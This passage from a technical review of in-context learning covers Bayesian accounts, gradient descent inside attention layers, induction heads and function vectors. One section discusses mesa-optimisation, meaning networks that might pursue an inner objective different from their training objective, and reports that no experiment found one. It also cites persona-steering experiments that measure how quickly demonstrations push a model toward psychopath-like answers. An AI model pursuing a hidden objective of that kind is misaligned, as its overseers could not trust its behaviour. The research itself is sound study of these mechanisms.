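Here b is the starting preference, negative when the model favours the ordinary labels. γ is the strength of the evidence, α is how quickly further demonstrations lose value, and a is the effect of steering. The exponent comes from earlier findings that a model's loss on the n-th demonstration falls roughly as n^(−α), so the total over N demonstrations grows as N^(1−α). The square-root column above corresponds to α = ½.

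Under this equation, steering shifts the whole curve sideways. In the square-root example, steering that adds 3 to the log odds lowers the halfway point from about 40 demonstrations to about 13, and steering that subtracts 3 raises it to about 81.

The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set describing a persona such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The model saw up to 128 demonstrations, all answered as the persona would answer. The probability of a persona-matching answer followed the predicted sigmoid. On held-out data, Bigelow and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured probabilities for the five personas. The correlation was 0.96 for the swapped labels, which took many more demonstrations to have their full effect. On the personas, the correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 for two other models of similar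 size and for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted a persona after only a few demonstrations.

These are strong results for an equation with four fitted numbers, but the held-out data differed from the rest in steering strength, not context length. Bigelow and colleagues therefore showed that the equation can fill in the curve for a new steering strength when the full curves for other strengths are known. An evaluator who has tested only short contexts has the harder problem of predicting behaviour in long ones. The equation also describes averages over 100 random prompts per setting, so a particular prompt may behave differently. Very strong steering broke the pattern and moved the yes-or-no answers towards 50:50.

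The discount α departs from Bayes' rule. If the demonstrations are independent and equally informative, the hundredth should count as much as the first.

### Whether models update by the right amount

Coin flips are a simpler test because the right answer is known. Someone who starts out thinking every bias is equally likely should put the probability of heads on the next flip at (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). After seven heads in ten flips, that is 8/12, or 67%.

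*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that language models start with inaccurate prior expectations about coins but then update their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the error came from the prior rather than the updating. The predictions also tended not to reflect a direct statement of the coin's bias and depended more on the flips in the prompt. This fits poorly with an account that treats both instructions and demonstrations as evidence, because a plain statement of the bias should affect predictions as much as many flips would.

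The updating looks worse in newer tests. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 coin flips, one at a time over a conversation. The predictions moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between different coins. But the small models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the large models often became too confident and their predictions drifted towards 0% or 100%. Some of the error came from the conversational format, since the small models in particular gave different predictions when they saw all the flips in a single prompt.

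Another of their tests separates the two parts of the Bayesian formula. A model read up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then had to name the type, which corresponds to p(c | x), and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predicted ratings. Telling a model to assume the type it had judged most likely sometimes helped. A Bayesian learner would not need this instruction, because its prediction would already use that inference. Samanta and colleagues point out that the comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which saw only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions.

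### A test that works for any prior

If the prior can be chosen freely, a Bayesian account can fit a wide range of behaviour after the fact. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for a test that would not depend on the prior. They considered *exchangeable* data, meaning data whose order carries no information. For example, if the same 50 patients had enrolled in a drug trial in a different order, the evidence about the drug would be the same. De Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, a learner whose probabilities ignore order is equivalent to a Bayesian who treats each observation as an independent draw from an unknown distribution.

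Exchangeability has a consequence that researchers can check by having the model generate data, known as the *martingale property*:

p(next observation | data) = p(k-th future observation | data), for every k

A model that has seen 50 coin flips might give heads a 60% chance. If it then generates 20 more flips, adds them to its context and predicts again, the new prediction may be 55% or 66% in a single run. If the model is doing Bayesian inference, the average over many runs must stay at 60%, because the generated flips contain no information that the model didn't already have. Falck and colleagues use the term "introspective hallucinations" for cases where the average moves, meaning that the model's predictions shift because of data it generated itself.

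Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2, Mistral and several GPT models on coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve and synthetic patient records. With 50 observed flips and 25 generated by the model, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. With 100 generated flips, models fell outside that range more often. Most models clearly failed on the bell-curve numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records. In a separate check on coin flips, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 became certain of the coin's bias more slowly than a Bayesian would as observations accumulated. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

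The failures on long runs are weaker evidence than those on short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues make this point and therefore rely mainly on short runs.

More basically, the test applies only to a Bayesian who believes that order is irrelevant. Language models learn from text, in which order nearly always matters. The documents in Xie and colleagues' theory are not exchangeable either, so even a perfect Bayesian trained on them could react to the order of demonstrations. Rearranging the same four demonstrations changed the accuracy of their transformers by 10 to 40%. The violations therefore rule out the account in which a model treats demonstrations as independent draws, which the log-odds sum also assumes, but they don't rule out every Bayesian account.

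*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same drift in ordinary question answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in its context. Its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. As the paper notes, a settled average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

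On a test of common sense, the distribution that long runs settled into gave the right answer for 50% of questions, compared with 78% when the researchers asked each question once. Starting each run with five answers that the model had given independently raised the figure back to 78% and removed much of the drift. Further training against drift also reduced it, but didn't always improve how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

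### What order sensitivity costs

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) is a reply to Falck and colleagues. It accepts that models violate exchangeability and measures how much worse this makes their predictions. The measure is loss in bits, calculated with base-2 logarithms, so predicting a fair coin gives a loss of 1 bit per flip. If outcomes follow the Bayesian prediction b and the model predicts q, the average extra loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(b ‖ q).

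Let q_g be the model's prediction when it reads the examples in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over many orders. Chlon and colleagues prove that

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

The first term on the right is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over orders. J, which is never negative, is the extra error from reading the examples in one arbitrary order. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 50% and the model predicts 60% for one order and 40% for another. The average is 50%, so the first term is zero, and J is about 0.03 bits.

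The measured gaps were of a similar size. With 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B used 0.020 extra bits per prediction on coin flips and 0.039 on sequences of four symbols. Qwen2.5-14B used 0.011 and 0.022. (The researchers mixed 1% of a uniform guess into each prediction to avoid extreme penalties.) When they averaged the 7B model's coin predictions over different orderings of the observations, the gap fell to about 0.002 bits on a closely related measure, so most of the error seems to have come from the order of the observations.

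They traced the sensitivity to positional encodings, which give a transformer the position of each token. Small transformers trained without these encodings gave the same prediction for every order, up to rounding error. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each demonstration cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21, but it seriously hurt performance on a task in which the first demonstration had a special meaning. Positional encodings can't simply be removed, because the meaning of much of a model's input depends on order.

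The best figures come from simple tasks with long contexts. With only four observations in the four-symbol task, both models were more than 0.1 bits from the Bayesian prediction even after averaging over orders. When Qwen2.5-7B continued a list of number pairs that followed a noisy straight line, the figure was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100.

A change that matters can also produce only a small loss in bits. In the example with 60% and 40%, the order of the examples decides which answer the model prefers, although the loss is only 0.03 bits. Chlon and colleagues' measure suits claims about average prediction, but a claim about every ordering needs the worst case. In their small transformers, the worst order they sampled added between 0.005 and 0.010 bits per token, compared with about 0.002 for the average over orders. How much the order of examples changes results on practical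 tasks is a separate, empirical question.

### Efficiency in long contexts

A model could make good predictions on average and still waste much of the evidence in a long prompt. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) measured this by counting how many demonstrations a transformer needs to reach a given accuracy and dividing by the number an optimal Bayesian learner needs. Joo and Klabjan trained small transformers on noisy curves, each the sum of up to ten pairs of sine and cosine waves. The learner had to infer the number of waves and the size of each.

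For easy targets, those reached with about 19 demonstrations or fewer, the transformers needed at most about 1.1 times as many demonstrations as the optimal learner. For the most demanding targets, they needed about 1.45 times as many. Their error kept falling as the prompt grew, but the distance between their predictions and the optimal ones stopped shrinking early. The inefficiency appeared within the 50 demonstrations used in training, so unfamiliar prompt lengths can't fully explain it.

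Joo and Klabjan attribute the pattern to an excess error that persists however many demonstrations the transformer is given. Suppose the optimal learner's error after t demonstrations is 1/√t and the transformer's is always 0.01 higher. To reach an error of 0.2, the optimal learner needs 25 demonstrations and the transformer needs 28. To reach 0.05, they need 400 and 625. The same excess error requires many more extra demonstrations when the target is stricter, because later demonstrations reduce the error more slowly.

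They argue that this inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their proof assumes, based on experiments with small transformers, that the excess error stays above some fixed level in long contexts. Larger models and longer training prompts reduced the excess without changing its overall pattern. Whether the excess persists in a frontier model with a million-token context would have to be measured. The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' equation is consistent with this inefficiency, since it also makes each further demonstration add less than Bayes' rule would allow.

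### Acting like a Bayesian and computing a posterior

A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias predicts heads on the next flip with probability (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). A program can produce the same prediction by keeping two counts and doing one division, without representing how probable each possible bias is. So even if a network's predictions matched a Bayesian's perfectly, that would not show that the network computes a posterior over hidden tasks.

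Chlon and colleagues looked for such a calculation inside Qwen2.5-7B. They could read the number of observations and the number of ones almost perfectly from its activations. When they copied the part of the activations that carries this information from one prompt into another, the difference between the scores of the two answers moved more than 80% of the way to its value in the first prompt. Copying random parts had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model keeps and uses these counts, but counts are compatible with either procedure, and Chlon and colleagues say their results do not show literal posterior distributions inside the model.

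They also compared the models with a learner that predicts each symbol at the frequency seen so far. With four observations in the four-symbol task, the 7B model was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. By 256 observations the two predictions nearly coincide. The small gaps from the Bayesian prediction reported at that length would therefore look much the same for a model that only tracked frequencies.

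Bigelow and colleagues' equation also doesn't show that a model computes a posterior. They interpret steering as a change in the prior, but in the equation steering only adds a constant to the log odds. An ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, could fit the same curve without using Bayes' rule. To show this, researchers would have to find internal quantities that represent the probabilities of different tasks, and show that changing only those quantities alters the answers as the formula requires. The film-rating test gives some reason to doubt that models compute a posterior, because the models' stated beliefs about the user did not match their predictions.

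The distinction affects how far an evaluator can extrapolate. A fitted curve supports claims about contexts like those used to fit it, such as prompts with flipped labels and up to 128 demonstrations. To predict behaviour in a new kind of context, the evaluator would need to know the procedure, the set of tasks the model considers and the prior probability of each. That information is available for Xie and colleagues' artificial dataset, which has five hidden tasks, but nobody has it for a model trained on a large part of the web.

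## In-context learning as an optimiser inside the network

The Bayesian account doesn't specify what calculation produces a model's answers. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a network encodes a smaller model in its activations and updates that model as examples appear in the context. If so, a single *forward pass*, one run through the layers from input to prediction, would carry out a learning algorithm such as gradient descent, fitting the smaller model to the examples.

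Knowing the algorithm would help researchers predict a model's answers, as knowing the prior would in the Bayesian account. But if language models worked this way, ordinary training would have produced networks with optimisers inside them, the possibility that Anwar and colleagues raised.

### One gradient step in one layer of attention

The simplest version of the idea comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who found weights that make one attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. Suppose the task is to find w in y = wx. The demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is x = 3. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

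L(w) = ½[(1w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

A gradient step multiplies each demonstration's shortfall by its input, adds up the results and moves w by that sum times the step size. At w = 0 the shortfalls are 2 and 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the new weight is

w = 0 + 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

and the prediction for the query is 3 × 1 = 3. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the demonstrations instead of summing it, which only rescales the step size.)

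Attention can reach the same number without ever computing w. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each position it reads, and uses the strength of each match to weight a *value* vector from that position. Standard attention first passes the matches through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. *Linear attention* leaves out the softmax. If the inputs serve as keys, the labels as values and the number 3 as the query, a linear attention head with a scaling factor of 0.1 outputs

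0.1 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 3

The two calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order.

The layer also updates the demonstrations by subtracting the current prediction from each label. At w = 1 the predictions are 1 and 2, so the demonstrations become (1, 1) and (2, 2), where the new labels are the remaining errors. A second layer of the same kind adds 0.1 × [(3 × 1) × 1 + (3 × 2) × 2] = 1.5 to the prediction, making it 4.5, the same result as a second gradient step. A stack of K such layers can therefore run K steps. Exact least squares, which finds the best w in one calculation, gives w = 10/5 = 2 and a prediction of 6. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 6.

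The construction assumes that each input shares a token with its label, but in ordinary text they are in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a trained two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. Just before its performance jumped, its first layer had become sensitive to the token next to each input. They took this as evidence that the first layer copies each label into the same token as its input and the second does the gradient step. Induction heads, the main rival explanation of in-context learning, also copy tokens.

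### What networks trained on regression learn

Such weights exist, but training may not find them. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on prompts that each contained examples of a new linear function with 20 inputs. Without noise, least squares recovers such a function exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. Garg and colleagues ruled out memorisation because the test functions were very different from those in training.

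Akyürek and colleagues found that as they varied the depth of such a network and the noise in its data, its predictions went from resembling gradient descent to resembling ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) or exact least squares. The widest and deepest networks approached the Bayesian answer. They also found traces of quantities these algorithms use, including the fitted weights, in the late layers. They called this evidence preliminary, but it is still better than evidence from matching outputs alone.

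For a single layer of linear attention, the evidence includes the weights themselves. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on regression tasks, each with ten examples of ten inputs. After they corrected for scale, the trained weights visibly matched their construction. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the match by showing that one gradient step is the best a single layer of this kind can do.

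Deeper networks are harder to interpret. Networks with two or five linear attention layers outperformed gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to even out how much they vary in different directions. But averaging the five-layer network's weights with the constructed weights now increased the loss, so the two matched more in behaviour than in weights. The match was also worse with softmax attention.

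Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers are doing something else. Gradient descent is a *first-order* method, which uses only the slope of the loss. *Second-order* methods also use its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. In the example above, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5, and least squares has to divide by it. A method called iterative Newton starts from a rough estimate m of 1/5 and repeatedly replaces it with 2m − 5m². The weight at each stage is 10m. If m starts at 0.1, the predictions for the query are:

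| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5 | 5.8125 | 5.9999 |

The fifth prediction of Newton's method matches the one gradient descent makes after 16 steps. The two methods agree exactly for the first two steps, so we could not use a very shallow network to determine which one training favours.

Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with softmax attention and fitted a new output layer at every depth to see what the network would have predicted there. Each middle layer improved the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations, and some layers improved it by as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The network also predicted well when the inputs varied far more in some directions than others, which slows gradient descent badly but barely affects Newton's method. They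 also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations with only a few more than k layers.

The gradient descent and Newton explanations differ less than they seem to. GD++ also corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can mimic iterative Newton and converge as fast. Their comparison relies on errors and fitted weights inferred from predictions, so it is better evidence of how quickly the network converges than of the steps it takes.

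Newer studies have found other algorithms. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a small transformer mainly calculated the least-squares answer directly, using layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers by its spread. A second mechanism, which the study did not identify, then improved the fit. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to imitate gradient descent on a classification problem learned a version with normalised steps instead. Researchers therefore have to check which algorithm a network learned, even when they chose the one it was trained to copy.

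### Failures outside the training distribution

An algorithm specifies an answer for every input, so testing a network on data unlike its training data is a better way to check whether it has learned the algorithm. Poor predictions on such data don't rule out gradient descent, because gradient descent can also fail there. Suppose the demonstrations were (3, 6) and (6, 12), with the step size still at 0.1. The right weight is still 2, but one gradient step gives 9 and the next gives −22.5, because the step size is too large for these inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their single trained layer got worse on larger inputs just as gradient descent with a fixed step size did, which is good evidence that the layer had learned the algorithm.

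Standard transformers fail in ways that the proposed algorithms do not. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless least-squares problems with five unknowns. If layers corresponded to steps, the error should have kept falling with depth, but going from 32 to 64 layers made almost no difference. The mean squared error stalled near 10⁻⁸, about a million times higher than gradient descent reaches in the same number format. Scaling the data up by a factor of ten increased a 12-layer transformer's error by a factor of about 10⁸, while gradient descent kept roughly the same precision.

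Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to softmax attention, because a single layer of it cannot exactly multiply two numbers or square one. Using linear attention and a special training procedure, they trained networks to perform individual gradient steps almost as precisely as the number format allows. This suggests that results about linear attention, which make up most of the theory, may not apply to the standard architecture, which uses softmax.

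*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) tested a different kind of shift. Each prompt contained 40 examples of a 20-dimensional problem, but the training inputs varied in only ten of those dimensions. The trained transformer did well on new functions when the inputs stayed within those ten dimensions, and failed when they used all 20. Least squares works in both cases because it uses whatever directions the examples cover. Restricting the functions instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Hill and colleagues could also predict failure from the network's activations, because prompts like those in training produced a characteristic pattern associated with low loss.

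These experiments rule out the claim that the transformers had learned least squares as statisticians define it, but they don't show that the networks lacked a learning algorithm. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, training provides no signal for setting the weights that apply to that direction. If the training functions are all constant along the same directions, the best predictor will be too. In either case, a network could still run a good regression algorithm that has the training distribution built into it.

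*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) interprets the results of Hill and colleagues more pessimistically, as consistent with memorisation instead of an algorithm, and links them to evidence that language models solve arithmetic problems with a patchwork of heuristics. Memorising particular functions cannot explain the regression results, since the transformers handled new functions from the familiar range. But there is good support for Rezaee's more cautious conclusion that performing well at in-context regression doesn't prove a model has learned a general procedure.

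*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer's in-context learning can remain accurate under certain shifts between training and test tasks. To rely on such a guarantee, an evaluator would have to know which kind of shift a deployed model faces. The diversity of the training tasks affects which strategy a network learns.

### Whether pretrained language models do this

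All the networks above were trained only on regression or classification problems. A language model is trained on text, with no indication that its input will consist of examples of a function. The Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* criticises von Oswald and colleagues' abstract for suggesting, on a quick reading, an explanation of how GPT models learn from a few examples. Von Oswald and colleagues do state a general hypothesis about transformers, but they also say that their findings probably explain only part of a complex process.

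Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate the claim that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. They tested the second claim mainly on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. On four text classification datasets, they compared the model given one to eight demonstrations in its prompt with the model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. They measured each version's accuracy and recorded the ten tokens to which it gave the highest probability.

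Prompting and fine-tuning behaved differently. Their predictions differed more than those from two prompts that gave the same demonstrations in different orders. On a news classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues say that fine-tuning needed many more examples than prompting to reach comparable accuracy.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt works like fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against the idea that it works like training a small model inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this inner model by fine-tuning only the value weights of a single layer, but they say it was not feasible to search every possible set of weights. Nobody knows where the inner model would be or what it would look like, so the hypothesis that it exists is hard to refute.

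Shen and colleagues point out that in a model like LLaMA, the published construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, whereas the real matrices are much denser. This argument is weaker than it seems. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their construction isn't unique, and the same calculation could use dense matrices if expressed in different coordinates.

The other argument is that language models are sensitive to the order of examples, while gradient descent on a batch is not. But in most language models no token can attend to later ones, and this alone can make the output of a stack of gradient-step layers depend on order. If the second demonstration above were (2, 5), two such layers would predict 5.70 with the demonstrations in one order and 5.64 in the other. Order remains a problem for the gradient-descent account, however, because Shen and colleagues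 found that LLaMA-7B was much more sensitive to it than fine-tuning methods that take examples one at a time.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the best-known positive result for language models, Dai and colleagues' finding that demonstrations and fine-tuning change a model's internal activity in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights and added a control that the original lacked, an untrained model that cannot learn in context. On their corrected measure of changes in attention output, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 over five datasets. On a measure based on attention patterns, the trained model scored higher on average, about 0.22 against 0.15, but not on every dataset.

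They also showed that the original measure could indicate similarity where there was none. Because it rescaled the activity before taking the difference, two unrelated random changes could score 0.25.

One reason to expect a mismatch between in-context learning and fine-tuning is that, in a forward pass, a layer can depend only on earlier layers, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals from later ones. Deutch and colleagues designed a form of gradient descent that trains each layer without signals from later layers. This raised the average similarity on the attention-output measure from 0.10 to 0.17 over six datasets, which is still low. They leave open the possibility of a looser correspondence than the one they tested. Both this study and that of Shen and colleagues used models that are small and old by late-2026 standards, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

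### Context as a change in weights

A newer result applies to transformers of any size, trained on anything. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, which they have since revised, proved that a context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as a certain change to its feedforward weights. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feedforward layer, a the output of attention at the query when the context is absent, and a′ the output when it is present. The change is

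ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives Wa′, so the feedforward layer receives the same signal as if the context were there. ΔW has *rank 1*, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row of numbers. Of all the changes to W that reproduce this signal, it is the smallest.

Dherin and colleagues choose weights for which this update becomes a gradient step, and the earlier example fits their choice. Let W be the single row (0, −1). Without the demonstrations, attention outputs a = (3, 0), and with them it outputs a′ = (1.5, −3), so the answer is Wa′ = 3. The formula gives ΔW = 3 × (3, 0)/9 = (1, 0), whose first entry is the weight that one gradient step produced.

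The formula holds whether or not the context contains anything to learn. If nonsense text had moved the output of attention to (3, −7), the network's output would have been 7 and the formula would have given ΔW = (2.33, 0). Dherin and colleagues say that the result holds for any prompt and for untrained weights.

They also show that as a prompt grows token by token, the weight changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, with a different loss at each step. In a remark, they explain that this follows from algebra alone. Suppose that two tokens move a weight from 0 to 5 and then to −2. A gradient step of size 1 on the loss −5w adds 5, and a step on the loss 7w subtracts 7, so a suitable choice of losses can reproduce any sequence of changes. In their view, the result is meaningful because the gradients measure how much each new token changes the output of attention. They also stress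 that the network never computes ΔW.

Their evidence that the implicit changes amount to learning comes from an experiment on a transformer trained on regression. The changes reduced the error at a similar rate to fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, and they pointed in similar directions. Like the earlier results, this one is about regression, and Deutch and colleagues' control shows why such comparisons need to include an untrained network.

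Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to every token position, every block, and the layer normalisation used in standard transformers. Including layer normalisation also requires a change to a bias term. They confirmed the result on a five-layer regression transformer. Their version covers generating a single token, so it doesn't yet describe answers with several tokens.

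The equivalent weight change, ΔW, generally depends on the query as well as the context, so verifying a model's behaviour in a given context by inspecting ΔW would require a new calculation for each query. Dherin and colleagues approximated the changes for up to 100 queries with a single fixed one. They tested this in a one-layer regression transformer. The more queries they used to fit the fixed change, the closer its predictions for other queries came to those of the full model. If this worked in language models, inspectors could study one fixed weight change, though it would only be approximate.

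### Having an optimiser and having an objective

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimisation in 2019. They call training the *base optimiser*, which selects weights according to a *base objective* such as prediction loss. A trained network is a *mesa-optimiser* if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective that the network itself represents. Training selects the network for its behaviour on training data, so this *mesa-objective* may differ from the base objective. The two objectives could favour the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour in a new context.

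Whether in-context learning involves mesa-optimisation depends on which of three claims is meant. The first is that transformers can *represent* an optimiser. This has been proved for gradient descent and iterative Newton, and *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can also approximate ridge regression and least squares to any desired accuracy. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out an inner optimiser, but these proofs don't show what training produces.

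A stronger claim is that a trained network is equivalent to an optimiser. For one layer of linear attention trained on regression, the match extends to the weights and to how both fail on unfamiliar data. In deeper regression networks, the match is approximate and largely limited to data like the training data. In language models, tests so far count against equivalence with ordinary fine-tuning but don't rule out other forms of optimisation. Dherin and colleagues' equivalence is exact in every transformer, but it also holds for networks that learn nothing, so it is not evidence of an optimiser.

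The most important claim for safety is that a network has an objective of its own. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) uses the term "mesa-objective" for the squared error that attention layers reduce on the data in the context. This is an objective in a weak sense. Given the demonstrations (3, 6) and (6, 12), the layer constructed earlier would raise this error from 90 to 1,102.5 in a single pass, and nothing in the layer would detect the increase. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would do the same outside a network, so the layer can still count as an optimiser. But its "objective" describes a fixed update rule, and that rule serves the same goal of accurate prediction that training rewarded.

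None of these experiments found a network pursuing a goal that differed from its training objective, and none was designed to look for one. To find one, researchers would have to identify a representation of the goal inside the network, change only that, and check that the network then pursues the new goal effectively in unfamiliar contexts. Matching outputs would not be enough either, because a large set of heuristics could produce the same answers.

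## The attention heads that carry in-context learning

Researchers who study inner optimisers start from an algorithm and look for signs of it in a network. Others start from the network's parts and test what an attention head does by disabling it or moving its output into another run, which they can do directly on pretrained language models. Two kinds of head are candidates for the main mechanism of in-context learning: induction heads, which copy, and function-vector heads, which carry information about the task.

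### How an induction head copies

Suppose a model reads the invented words "zib mol kep zib". If the sequence is repeating, the next word is "mol". A head in the first layer can find the earlier "zib", but the word it needs is the one after that, and nothing at the position of "mol" yet shows that "zib" came before it. The model therefore uses two heads in different layers. The earlier one copies information about each token into the position that follows it:

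| Position | Token | Information the earlier head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | zib | None |
| 2 | mol | The previous token was "zib" |
| 3 | kep | The previous token was "mol" |
| 4 | zib | The previous token was "kep" |

At position 4, the later head, called the *induction head*, attends to a position whose previous token was "zib". Position 2 matches, so the head raises the probability of the token there, "mol".

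Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred together in training, so the head isn't using memorised common word pairs.

Literal copying cannot solve the dax and wug prompt. "Dax" follows two of the earlier arrows and "wug" follows the other two, so copying what came after an arrow favours neither. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models also have heads that copy in a fuzzier way, by looking for similar items instead of identical ones. Such a head could match "coffee" with "butter" and "pillow" because of their doubled letters, and copy "dax". It could also match "coffee" with "garden" and "window" because none of them is soft, and copy "wug". The answer would depend on which similarities the model learned to use in training.

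"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and reported more than 50,000 tests that each disabled an attention head. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. Over the same period, the models became much better at predicting late tokens than early ones. Something else could have caused both changes, so the researchers altered the architecture to change when induction heads could form, and the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, disabling the induction heads removed much of the improvement.

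Olsson and colleagues rated their causal evidence as strong only for small models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong only for small models without feedforward layers. For large models, they relied on correlations and on the argument that the mechanism is probably the same as in small models because the measurements change smoothly with model size. That argument is fairly weak, since an overall measurement can change smoothly even when one mechanism replaces another.

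### How researchers extract a function vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson looked for a single activation that represents the demonstrated task (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023). They gave a model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved one. If the saved activation represents the task of naming a colour, the model should answer "Yellow". The saved activation cannot simply contain that answer, because it came from a prompt whose query was "Plum".

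Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. With neither demonstrations nor the inserted activation, the models kept only 10–20%. The inserted activation could override the prompt. When the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet but the activation came from a capitalisation task, LLaMA 7B capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

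Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such representations to individual heads with *causal mediation*, a method for testing whether an effect passes through a particular component. For antonyms, they first averaged each head's output at the last token over many normal prompts. They then shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, which made the right answer less likely, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from the normal prompts. The head's score is

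p(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability of "slow" as the opposite of "fast" from 10% to 25%, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues ranked GPT-J's 448 heads by their average score over prompts and tasks, and kept the top ten. The sum of these ten heads' average outputs on a task is that task's *function vector*.

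They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper demonstrations.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
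| Llama 2 70B, shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed 'The word "x" means', it produced the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. Vectors had much less effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that a function vector triggers a calculation in the layers above it rather than containing the answer. The tasks were familiar, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, so these experiments are more informative about task recognition than about task learning.

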